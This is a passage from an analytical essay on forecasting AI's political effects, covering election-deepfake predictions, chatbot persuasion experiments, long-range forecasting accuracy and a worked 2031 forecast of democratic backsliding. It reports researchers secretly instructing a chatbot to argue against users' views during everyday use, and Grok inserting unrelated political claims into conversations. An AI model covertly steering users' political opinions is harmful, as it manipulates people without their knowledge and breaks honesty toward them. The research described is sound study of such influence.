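The 80,000 Hours claim is the closest to the old mistake because it infers the political result directly from the arrival of the technology, as supporters of PNTR did from growth. *Position* is almost as unqualified about governments' incentives, but it urges governments to tax AI use before those incentives disappear, so it assumes that they can still respond. Risse's *Artificial Intelligence and the Past, Present, and Future of Democracy* cites the philosopher Langdon Winner's argument that a technology can establish patterns of power without being the only cause of political change. A road, for example, can connect people or keep some of them apart, depending on where planners put it.

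Conditional claims avoid the mistake only if someone can check the conditions. We can observe whether armies buy weapons that one person can command and whether legislatures restrict mass surveillance. "Unless we act" is too vague to check, because a forecaster can explain any outcome afterward by saying that people did or did not do enough.

Amodei's essay also contains a version of the optimists' error. He writes that AI could lead "inevitably and logically" to the conclusion that people need democracy to have a good future. He compares autocracy to feudalism, which he says became unworkable with the industrial revolution, implying that autocracy will stop working too. But he argues that autocracies equipped with AI would work frighteningly well. His conclusion is therefore that people should refuse to accept autocracy, which is no reason to expect that they will be able to.

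## The claim that AI will swing elections

Most forecasts about AI's political effects cannot be tested for years, but the claim that AI will swing elections can already be checked against the elections of 2024 and 2025 and the US midterms of 3 November 2026. Nobody has shown that AI decided any of them. Yet in experiments with paid participants, chatbots have changed people's political opinions by more than campaign advertisements usually do.

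### What people predicted before the 2024 elections

In January 2024, with almost three billion people due to vote over the next two years, the World Economic Forum (2024) ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of that period, in large part because AI could flood the world with false stories. The Forum wrote that false information "will present one of the biggest ever challenges" to democracy, and also that it "may radically disrupt" elections. The first statement is a prediction and the second only a warning, and readers could take away either, as Clinton's listeners could in 2000.

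According to IISD, a research institute that follows international policy, the Forum asked 1,490 experts how severe various risks would be. The ranking was easy to mistake for a probability, but a risk could rank high for severity and still be unlikely.

Aza Raskin, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, predicted in "The AI Dilemma", a widely viewed 2023 video, that 2024 would be the last human election. He meant that people would still run for office afterwards, but the side with more computing power would win. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was more careful, telling senators in May 2023 that chatbots' ability to manipulate and persuade was a significant concern with an election coming. In February 2024 the FBI director, Christopher Wray, said that AI was making it easier for foreign adversaries to interfere.

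There were skeptics too. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, predicted in 2023 that AI would not cause a misinformation apocalypse.

| Forecaster | Claim | Kind | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raskin, 2023 | 2024 will be the last human election | Flat prediction with a date | No sign of it |
| Altman, 2023 | Persuasion by chatbots is a significant concern | Warning | Cannot be wrong |
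| Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023 | No misinformation apocalypse | Flat prediction, in the negative | Correct so far |
| World Economic Forum, 2024 | Misinformation will be one of democracy's biggest challenges ever | Flat prediction, within two years | No agreed measure |
| World Economic Forum, 2024 | Misinformation may radically disrupt elections | Warning | Cannot be wrong |
| Wray, 2024 | AI makes foreign interference easier | Comparative claim | Probably correct, but silent on results |

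### What researchers found afterwards

In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan examined every case in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in elections around the world in 2024. Half of the 78 cases involved no attempt to deceive. In Venezuela, for example, journalists used AI presenters to read the news because they feared the government would punish real ones. For each of the 39 deceptive cases, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated what it would have cost to produce similar material without AI, such as by hiring a video editor or a voice actor. Their answer, quoted in Reason, was "no more than a few hundred dollars". One video in the database turned out to show a hired actor.

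They concluded that demand for false stories matters more than supply. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, agreed in *Deepfakes and the 2024 US Election* and added that people share such stories partly to show which side they are on. Schneier told PolitiFact that two of the biggest falsehoods before the American vote spread without much help from AI. One was that immigrants were eating people's pets, and the other was a set of invented claims about the government mishandling hurricane relief.

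The cost comparison is weaker for fakes made in large numbers. In January 2024 a New Orleans magician spent 20 minutes and $1 faking President Biden's voice for a robocall that told New Hampshire voters not to vote in the primary. A thousand fakes at a few hundred dollars each would be expensive, so AI's lower cost could matter once campaigns make fakes in bulk. The database also covers only cases that somebody noticed.

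Other reviews reached similar conclusions. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national center for AI research, found almost no evidence that AI had affected the European elections of 2024, according to Vice. It identified only 27 pieces of AI-generated content that went viral during the British, French and European Parliament campaigns. The Abundance Institute's *Part V*, which covers about 42 weeks of tracking in the United States, reports no evidence that AI harmed the electoral process or changed the outcome. This result suits the institute, which campaigns for light regulation of technology, but it matches what the other reviews found.

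All these researchers looked for fakes and then for signs of their influence. A fake that swayed half a percent of voters would leave no sign. Days before Slovakia's 2023 election, a fake recording of a candidate discussing how to rig the vote went viral, and his party lost. Schneier on Security's *AI and the 2024 Elections* says it is unclear whether such fakes had any real effect. Eric Wengrowski, whose company sells watermarks for AI content and so profits from worry about deepfakes, correctly told Tech Brew (2024) that nobody had a good way of measuring their impact.

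### The elections of 2025 and 2026

Days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a fake news broadcast showed Catherine Connolly withdrawing. She won with 63 percent of the vote. In New York, Andrew Cuomo's campaign posted an AI video attacking Zohran Mamdani, who beat him for mayor. Neither case suggests a large effect. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) draws on interviews with creators in India and with fact-checkers, journalists and officials in Taiwan. It helps explain why deception was less common than people feared. Many creators made their use of AI obvious, because hiding it could bring lawsuits or damage their reputations.

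Campaigns used AI far more in the 2026 midterms. The Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political advertising, identified 33 AI-generated ads by May, 164 by early September and 289 by the end of October. It found them by following news coverage, searching for disclaimers and watching for telltale images, so it certainly missed some, according to its September report, *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). Campaigns spent $187 million on the 289 ads, more than 3,000 times the 2024 total (Deck, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, 2026). More than 70 percent of AI campaign videos carried no disclosure (Rogelberg, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, 2026).

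Republican candidates and their allies accounted for 82 percent of these AI-generated advertisements and about 90 percent of the spending on them, and their party did badly. One group published six AI videos of James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, including one in which a lifelike Talarico called Jesus "a radical feminist". Talarico won. In North Carolina, the Republican leader of the state senate ran an advertisement that showed his opponent, a yoga teacher, tied in knots. She beat him 53 percent to 47. Webb Wright (2026), in Gizmodo's *The First AI Slop Election Is Over. The Slop Isn't Going Anywhere*, concluded that the advertisements clearly had not resonated with voters, and Javaid (2026) reached the same conclusion in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*.

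This conclusion goes further than the evidence. If AI advertisements gained a candidate one point in a year when his party's vote fell by six, he would do five points worse than last time and might lose, even though the advertisements had helped him. The results are evidence against the view that AI advertising would overpower everything else in a campaign, and against Raskin's prediction in particular. But they don't show whether the advertising had a small effect, or in which direction.

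### What the persuasion experiments measured

Experiments can detect small effects because researchers randomly choose who talks to a persuasive chatbot. The largest study, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues' *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), involved almost 77,000 people in Britain. They rated their agreement with political statements on a 100-point scale before and after discussing an issue with a chatbot that argued for one side. OpenAI's GPT-4o was 2.94 points, or 41 percent, more persuasive in conversation than in a single written message, which implies that a conversation moved people about 10 points. A month later, between 36 and 42 percent of the effect remained, or roughly 4 points.

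The chatbots persuaded people mostly by packing the conversation with facts and arguments. Tailoring the message to the individual mattered much less. The methods that made the chatbots more persuasive also made them less accurate.

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Nature, 2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested how chatbots affect support for candidates instead of issues. Before the 2024 election, about 2,300 Americans talked with a chatbot that supported Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters almost 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect of advertisements tested in earlier elections. The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points. Before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points. The American effects may have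 been smaller because voters already knew too much about Trump to change their minds easily.

A forecaster cannot simply convert a shift in opinion into a shift in votes. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, found that people were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition after a chatbot argued for it. But the versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures.

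### Why a campaign may not get the same effect

Participants in these studies were paid to have a political conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested whether a chatbot could change people's political views during everyday use. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they secretly instructed the chatbot to argue against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever a conversation gave it a natural opening. This continued for eight weeks. At the end, another group had one openly persuasive conversation about the same policy.

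| Treatment | Change in opinion (standard deviations) | Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

A shift of 0.034 standard deviations is very small compared with how widely people's answers vary. The single conversation had about ten times the effect of the eight weeks. Chance could explain the one-point change in support, since the plausible range ran from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 3.7.

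Part of the reason was that the chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw the subject mentioned. Velez and colleagues had chosen basic income because it fits easily into talk about jobs and money, and after the first five weeks they added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. Other subjects would have come up less often. Abortion, for example, appeared in 0.04 percent of conversations.

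When the chatbot did mention basic income, it also said less about it, typically 54 words compared with 212 in the open conversation. People who had more of these brief exchanges did not change their minds more. Longer arguments might have worked better, but users would have noticed them. Even with this restrained version, users rated the chatbot as more biased than the control group did and were less willing to keep using it.

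The experiment does not settle what a determined company could do. Velez and colleagues changed only the chatbot's instructions, whereas a company could train a model to persuade. They also studied one policy and paid people to have at least ten conversations a week, which probably created more chances to persuade them than ordinary use would.

Opponents' replies are a further obstacle in elections, and neither kind of experiment includes them. Talarico ran an advertisement in which he walked past television sets playing the AI attacks on him and denied them one by one. Another of his advertisements was labelled "Made by humans, not AI", according to Shuham (2026), in *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire*. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections* describes one more message, whoever made it, as "another drop in the ocean" because voters hear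 so much during a campaign, but allows that AI content could matter more where voters have little other information, as in some local races.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on exposure:

Change in vote share = share of voters reached × share of those persuaded × share of the effect that lasts

Suppose 2 percent of voters talk with a campaign's chatbot, it changes the votes of 5 percent of them, and 40 percent of those people stay persuaded until election day. The campaign gains 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.4, or 0.04 percent of the vote. In a state with six million voters, that is 2,400 votes. A gain that size would have reversed the 537-vote result in Florida in 2000, but hardly any other statewide result. If the chatbot reached half of all voters, the gain would be a full percentage point, before counting any response from the opposing campaign.

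A forecast that AI will swing some election somewhere is almost certain to come true, because almost anything, even the weather, can decide a close enough race. A forecast that AI will regularly swing major elections needs evidence that persuasive conversations with AI reach a large share of voters, and so far they don't.

### Whether the warnings prevented the harm

A forecast can fail because people act on it. Sixteen states had passed laws on election deepfakes before the 2024 vote. The consultant behind the Biden robocall received a $6 million fine and faced felony charges, although a jury acquitted him in 2025. PolitiFact noted that nobody repeated the stunt. AI companies also removed some abusers. In October 2026, OpenAI reported stopping Iranian operatives who had used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and place almost 100 fabricated stories with news outlets.

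Precautions may therefore explain some of the calm in 2024, but they do not explain well why voters in 2026 still did not behave as the boldest forecasts implied. Campaigns openly spent $187 million on AI advertisements in 2026. At least 29 states had laws by then. Most of these only require labels, and many apply only in the last 60 or 90 days before an election, according to FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*. Companies' safeguards had gaps too. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, tested popular chatbots and found that most could not recognize AI-generated images, even ones they had made themselves, according to *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026). *The Many Ways AI Could Disrupt the Midterms* (Political Wire, 2026) describes similar tests in which several chatbots produced realistic photographs of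 a man stuffing ballots into a mailbox.

Forecasters can also use "the warning worked" as an excuse, as Tetlock's experts used bad timing and outside shocks. To get credit for a successful warning, a forecaster has to give two probabilities beforehand, such as a 30 percent chance that deepfakes cause a disputed result if nobody acts and a 10 percent chance if states pass laws. If states pass laws, we score the 10 percent. The World Economic Forum gave neither probability, so nobody can tell whether its forecast was wrong or its warning worked.

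### Whether "it did not happen" is the next mistake

Kapoor and Narayanan have been right so far, but their success does not justify confidence about 2028. If AI had a 30 percent chance of visibly deciding a major national election in each two-year cycle, two cycles would still pass without this happening 49 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.7). The record since 2024 is strong evidence against forecasts of near-certain disruption but only weak evidence against a forecast of 30 percent.

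Voters are also encountering AI in new ways. In a survey by the American Association of Political Consultants Foundation, one in five voters planned to use AI to research a race on their ballot, and twice as many had already received election information in an AI search summary, according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026). Only 1 percent considered AI their most credible source. Both parties' allies now have groups that study how chatbots describe candidates and how to change those descriptions. Counting only deepfakes would miss this kind of influence.

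Americans still make little use of chatbots for elections. In the last week of September 2026, about 0.51 percent of their conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01 percent, or roughly 25 of the 250,000 conversations studied, asked for a voting recommendation. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* also found that people mostly want information from Claude, and want more of it as elections approach. But a person who asks a chatbot about a school board candidate is already paying attention to it, unlike the people the hidden persuader in Velez's experiment failed to reach, and in obscure races its answer may be most of what the voter reads.

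A company could influence such voters by favoring some sources over others, without inventing anything. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated topics, and users noticed immediately. Subtler changes would be harder to spot, though Velez and colleagues point out that outsiders could detect them by regularly asking the same questions and comparing the answers.

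Deepfakes may also do harm without changing votes. Walker (2026) reports in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* that experts worry voters will start to doubt real footage. A politician caught on camera could then call the recording fake. Forecasts about who wins elections do not cover this harm, so a forecaster who cares about it should predict it separately.

### The five checks

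Raskin named a year, but most of the others named neither a date nor a measure. "Disrupt" could mean a changed result, a false story that many people believe, or a loss of trust. The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026) repeated the general warning before the midterms, after the supposed "first AI election" of 2024. It also didn't make clear what result would confirm the warning.

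The claim that AI will swing elections has better evidence than the forecasts of 2000 did, because chatbots have changed people's opinions in randomized experiments. Kedzie's comparison of networks and freedom could not even establish that connected people changed their minds. The gap in the evidence on AI is between changing an opinion in a study and changing a vote in an election.

Forecasters considered how campaigns would adapt to AI but gave much less thought to how voters, opponents and companies would adapt to the campaigns. In a March 2026 Marist poll, 85 percent of Americans said they expected AI content to spread misinformation about the midterms. People who expect fakes are harder to fool, though some will also disbelieve things that are true.

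Consultants who sell AI advertisements, and firms that promise to improve what chatbots say about a candidate, gain when politicians believe that AI wins elections. But AI companies and opponents of regulation gain when people believe it makes no difference. Academic researchers have less stake in either belief, and their experiments support neither extreme.

Most of the 2024 warnings fail the last check because no result could have counted against them. The skeptics should face the same check. Kapoor and Narayanan's view would be hard to defend if an experiment like Velez's found that ordinary chatbot use moved votes by several points, or if surveys found that one voter in five was asking a chatbot whom to vote for.

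## How to forecast AI's political effects

The five checks help readers find the weak points in someone else's forecast. Writing a better one also takes a procedure and a realistic idea of how far ahead people can predict. Tetlock's earlier study of experts mostly covered forecasts one to five years ahead, but claims about AI and democracy usually look ten or twenty-five years ahead.

### How accurate long-range forecasts have been

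In 1988 and 1997 Tetlock also asked some experts to forecast events up to 25 years away. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored those forecasts after the last came due in 2022. Both groups estimated the chance that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years, and the 1997 group also estimated the chance that particular borders would change. Over 25 years, changes occurred in 12 percent of the nuclear cases and 23 percent of the border cases.

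Specialists in nuclear weapons clearly beat other well-informed forecasters on the nuclear questions, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057. When they gave a country better than even odds of going nuclear, they were wrong 23 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for the others. Specialists in border conflicts had no advantage on the border questions, scoring 0.097 against 0.092 for the other forecasters. Both groups mostly beat a rule that gave every country the true average rate of change, which nobody could have known in advance.

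A plausible reason for the difference is that a nuclear program takes years and leaves traces that specialists can read, while a border can move because one government falls or another invades. AI's political effects look more like the border questions, because they depend on what leaders, courts and voters decide. If so, knowing a lot about AI or about a country may improve a long-range forecast less than people expect.

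Tetlock and colleagues also chose slow-changing subjects to give forecasters a chance. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up, attributes the good scores partly to easy questions and partly to unusually able forecasters. Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and they spent about a minute on each country. Averaging many people's estimates improved accuracy, most of all for the 25-year forecasts.

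There is little other evidence. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* looked for forecasts made at least ten years ahead and found it hard to learn much from them. Many were too vague to judge, such as a 1964 forecast that automation would have advanced by 2000 to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines", which didn't define what would count as one. Most forecasts gave no probabilities, and the researchers who ran the best-known studies had apparently never gone back to check their forecasts.

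The review corrected the common belief that expert accuracy collapses within five years. In Tetlock's earlier data, accuracy started low and declined slowly. Experts' forecasts captured about 16 percent of the variation in outcomes one or two years ahead, and about 13 percent over longer periods, usually three to five years.

### What forecasters missed about AI

The best set of scored forecasts about AI comes from a 2022 tournament with 169 participants, including experts and "superforecasters" (people with outstanding records in earlier contests). According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the 172 questions now have answers.

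In July 2025 AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent chance and the experts 8.6 percent. Their Brier scores were about 0.95 and 0.84, where 1 is the worst possible. Across this question and three tests of AI's knowledge and reasoning, the superforecasters had given an average chance of 9.7 percent to the progress that occurred, and the experts 24.6 percent.

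The same people were too optimistic about green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. So we can't correct such forecasts by always assuming that technology will move faster. Over all 38 questions, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, which were to assume no change and to assume that the current trend would continue.

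The Forecasting Research Institute's newer forecasts about AI went out of date within months. Since 2025 it has regularly surveyed experts, superforecasters and members of the public for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that in late 2025 the median expert expected the best model to solve 14 percent of a set of hard programming problems in 2026, and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed. One reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so 33 percent meant five correct answers.

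In spring 2026 the panel forecast how long a software task AI could complete with 80 percent reliability, measured by the hours the task would take a human expert. The median expert expected AI to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours by 8 May, before the survey closed.

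### Whether faster AI makes political forecasts worse

Being wrong about a technology does not always mean being wrong about its political effects. China's economy grew more than Rowen assumed, but that growth did not make the country freer. The surge in AI-generated campaign advertisements had no clear effect on the 2026 midterms. Before a new AI capability changes how a country is governed, people in power have to adopt it, and everyone else has a chance to react.

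Errors about AI progress matter more when a political forecast depends on AI crossing a threshold. If a few people can stage a coup only once AI can replace soldiers and officials, a forecaster who is ten years off about when AI can do that will be ten years off about when such a coup becomes possible. Fast progress also makes base rates less reliable, since no country in the historical record had such systems.

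The LEAP panel's forecasts show how much can depend on the pace of AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the panel's median expert expected the number of authoritarian states among the ten largest economies to stay at about two, China and Russia, through 2040. In a rapid scenario where AI matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work, the median expert gave a roughly 25 percent chance that at least two of the other eight would also become authoritarian.

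If the eight countries' fates were independent, the panel's estimate would imply a chance of about 12 percent for each. Freedom House reports that 76 of the 87 countries it rated Free in 2005 stayed Free over the next twenty years. Most of the other 11, about 13 percent of the total, became Partly Free, which is a much smaller fall. Either rapid AI would be far more dangerous to democracies than anything in recent decades, or the panel's estimate is too high.

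We can't yet use forecasters' track records to judge which of their long-term views are right. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, people's accuracy on near-term questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks. For now, it makes sense to give separate forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress, look five or six years ahead instead of twenty-five, and revise the forecasts every year.

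### Writing the forecast

A forecast should name a measure, a date and a probability. Without a number, it can be misread. According to Open Philanthropy's review, the American Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy in 1961 that a planned landing by Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs had a "fair chance" of success. The man who wrote those words later said he had meant odds of three to one against. Kennedy apparently took them as encouragement, and the landing failed.

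Professional forecasters can get the wording wrong too. One question in the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP survey asked panelists what share of the panel would later describe AI progress as slow, moderate or rapid. The institute first reported the answers as the probability of each outcome. But someone who is certain that progress will be moderate may still expect a quarter of the panel to call it rapid. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explained the problem. The institute then revised its report, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

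The next step is to find a base rate, and the choice of comparison group can matter more than anything that follows. For China, the chance of a transition by 2025 ranged from 22 to 63 percent depending on which countries we compared it with, so it is safer to try several groups and report the range. The rate also has to fit the period. A 10 percent risk over five years becomes 41 percent over 25 years if the risk stays constant, but most people in Tetlock's long-range study raised their estimates too little for longer periods.

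The forecaster then uses a causal chain to explain why this case might differ from the average, giving each step a probability that assumes the earlier steps have happened, as with AI exports and democratic reform. We can write Clinton's argument about private business as five steps: the private sector grows, its owners and employees stop depending on the state, they want a say in government, they organize to demand it, and the party gives way. If each step had an 80 percent chance, all five would have a 33 percent chance (0.8⁵). Someone who finds every step likely can easily assume that the result is likely too.

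Treating one causal chain as the only route to an outcome is also a mistake. China might have liberalized after a split among its leaders or a financial crisis, without any pressure from business. Three independent routes, each with a 33 percent chance, would give a 70 percent chance that at least one succeeded. Real routes usually overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but still well above 33 percent.

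A forecast of AI's political effects should always include how the people in power will respond. Forecasters can ask what those people stand to lose, what their easiest countermeasure would be, and whether they have used it before. In 2000, for example, the Chinese government's easiest countermeasure to the internet was to make companies police their users. In a democracy, forecasters also have to consider how courts, voters and opposition parties would respond to a government that used AI against its critics.

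If the outcome depends on policy, the forecast needs separate probabilities with and without the policy, as in the example of deepfake laws. The gap between them may not be the policy's effect, because governments that adopt a law may differ from others in many ways. The LEAP panel's 25 percent has the same limitation, because rivalry between great powers might cause rapid AI progress and also damage democracy directly.

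Finally, forecasters should name early signs and state how much each would change their estimate. Gilley named signs to watch in China, but readers could not tell how much confidence in his forecast should fall when those signs failed to appear.

### A worked forecast for 2031

Suppose we want to forecast how many of the 88 countries that Freedom House rated Free for 2025 will lose that rating by 2031. We count a country if any of the yearly reports covering 2026 to 2031 rates it Partly Free or Not Free, even if it later recovers. The last report should appear in early 2032.

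The ratings suggest two base rates. Of 87 Free countries, 76 stayed Free after 2005, which implies that about 0.67 percent lose the rating each year, or 3.5 of today's 88 in six years. But that group leaves out countries that became Free later and slipped back, such as Sierra Leone, which kept the rating for only one year. Counting those too, eight countries out of a little under 90 lost the rating from 2010 to 2017 (Mexico, Ukraine, Mali, Indonesia, Sierra Leone, the Dominican Republic, Lesotho and Montenegro). That is about 1.1 percent a year, or nearly six countries in six years. Our World in Data's *Free country* (2026) has the ratings back to 1972, so anyone can repeat the count for other periods.

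We assume a rate between the two, 0.9 percent a year, which gives 4.6 countries. A fuller forecast would give each country its own probability and add them up, because the risks differ greatly. Finland scored 100 out of 100 for 2024, while Lesotho, which had regained its Free rating, scored 66.

To estimate AI's effect, we can write a chain for the route that worries people most, in which an elected government uses AI against its critics. Every number in this table is an assumption:

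| Step | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| Free countries whose governments seriously try to weaken courts, the press or elections by 2031 | 15 |
| Chance that such a government uses AI against its critics on a large scale | 60% |
| Chance that courts, voters and companies fail to stop it | 30% |
| Chance that this costs the country a Free rating it would otherwise have kept | 25% |

Multiplying these gives 15 × 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.25, or about 0.7 additional countries. AI could also harm democracies in other ways, for example by causing unemployment and unrest, or help them, for example by making corruption easier to expose. We assume that these other effects cancel out. We also consider a more extreme possibility, that AI doubles the yearly rate of loss.

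| AI's effect | Expected losses by 2031 | Chance of seven or more losses | Assumed weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.6 | 18% | 50% |
| The chain above | 5.3 | 28% | 40% |
| Doubles the yearly rate | 9.1 | 82% | 10% |

Weighting the three possibilities gives a forecast of 5.4 countries losing the rating and a 29 percent chance that seven or more will. Someone who expects no effect from AI would put that chance at 18 percent. If seven or more countries lose the rating, the 29 percent forecast will have a Brier score of 0.50 and the 18 percent forecast 0.67. If fewer do, the scores will be 0.08 and 0.03.

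These chances assume that countries lose their ratings independently, but losses tend to cluster in the same years. The eight losses from 2010 to 2017 all fell in four of those years. Very high and very low totals are so somewhat more likely than the table shows.

Suppose that laws against mass surveillance halved the chance that these governments would use AI on a large scale, from 60 to 30 percent (also an assumption). The chain would then add about 0.3 countries instead of 0.7. A legislator should not expect such laws to change the total much by 2031, but could still reasonably support them.

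An early sign would be six or more losses by the report covering 2028. If there were exactly six, the probability that something had doubled the rate would rise from 10 to about 36 percent, under the same assumptions. That would not show that AI was responsible, since a war or a recession could also double the rate. We would also have to check whether the losses were concentrated in the countries that used AI most against critics.

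Measures of which countries are most exposed to AI could help with that comparison but are at an early stage. *AI-Amplified Democratic Backsliding*, a post on the forum LessWrong, scores countries from 86.2 for Denmark to 28.6 for China, and the ten highest are all liberal democracies. If such a score mostly reflects how strong a democracy already is, it will predict which countries decline whether or not AI plays a part.

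### Limits of the method

The result depends on whose ratings we use. The V-Dem Institute (2026) counts Italy, the United Kingdom and the United States among the countries where democracy has begun to decline. Freedom House took three points from the United States and two from Italy for 2025, but still rates both Free. The United States has lost 12 points since 2005 and stands at 81, so it could keep declining for years without changing category. Forecasting a country's score as well as its category would capture more of this decline, and using two indexes would show how much the result depends on the choice of index. For outcomes that are hard to define, Open Philanthropy's review suggests naming judges in advance and forecasting what they will decide.

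People who need to persuade others have little reason to follow this method. Clinton could hardly have won votes in Congress by saying that trade would raise the chance of a freer China from 10 to 20 percent. Outsiders may have to write down the numbers that advocates leave out. Tetlock and colleagues extend his earlier proposal for policy debates by asking each side to state in advance how much each result would change its mind. Government analysts could also learn to do this work, since research has shown that training can improve people's forecasting, according to fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy*.

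The method is weakest for events that have never happened, such as an AI-enabled coup in a rich democracy. There is no base rate, so the estimate rests entirely on the causal chain. The Brier score is also a poor way to judge such forecasts. Suppose one person gives the coup a 0.1 percent chance and another gives it 5 percent. If it happens, their Brier scores will be 0.998 and 0.90, almost equally bad, although the second person thought the coup 50 times as likely.

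Tetlock and colleagues recommend logarithmic scoring for catastrophes. The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. If a catastrophe occurred, someone who had given it a 0.1 percent chance would score 6.9, and someone who had given it 5 percent would score 3.0. They use nuclear war as an example. In 1997 their nuclear specialists put the chance of one within 25 years at 11 percent, and the other forecasters put it at 18 percent. No war came, so the specialists scored better, but they would have scored worse if one had broken out.

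Even a good scoring rule helps little here, because we cannot tell from one country's uneventful decade whether the chance of a coup was 0.1 percent or 5 percent. Governments must still decide how much to spend on prevention, and they can compare the cost of precautions with the expected harm across that range. Some precautions, such as buying military AI from several suppliers, may be worth their cost even if the chance is only 0.1 percent.
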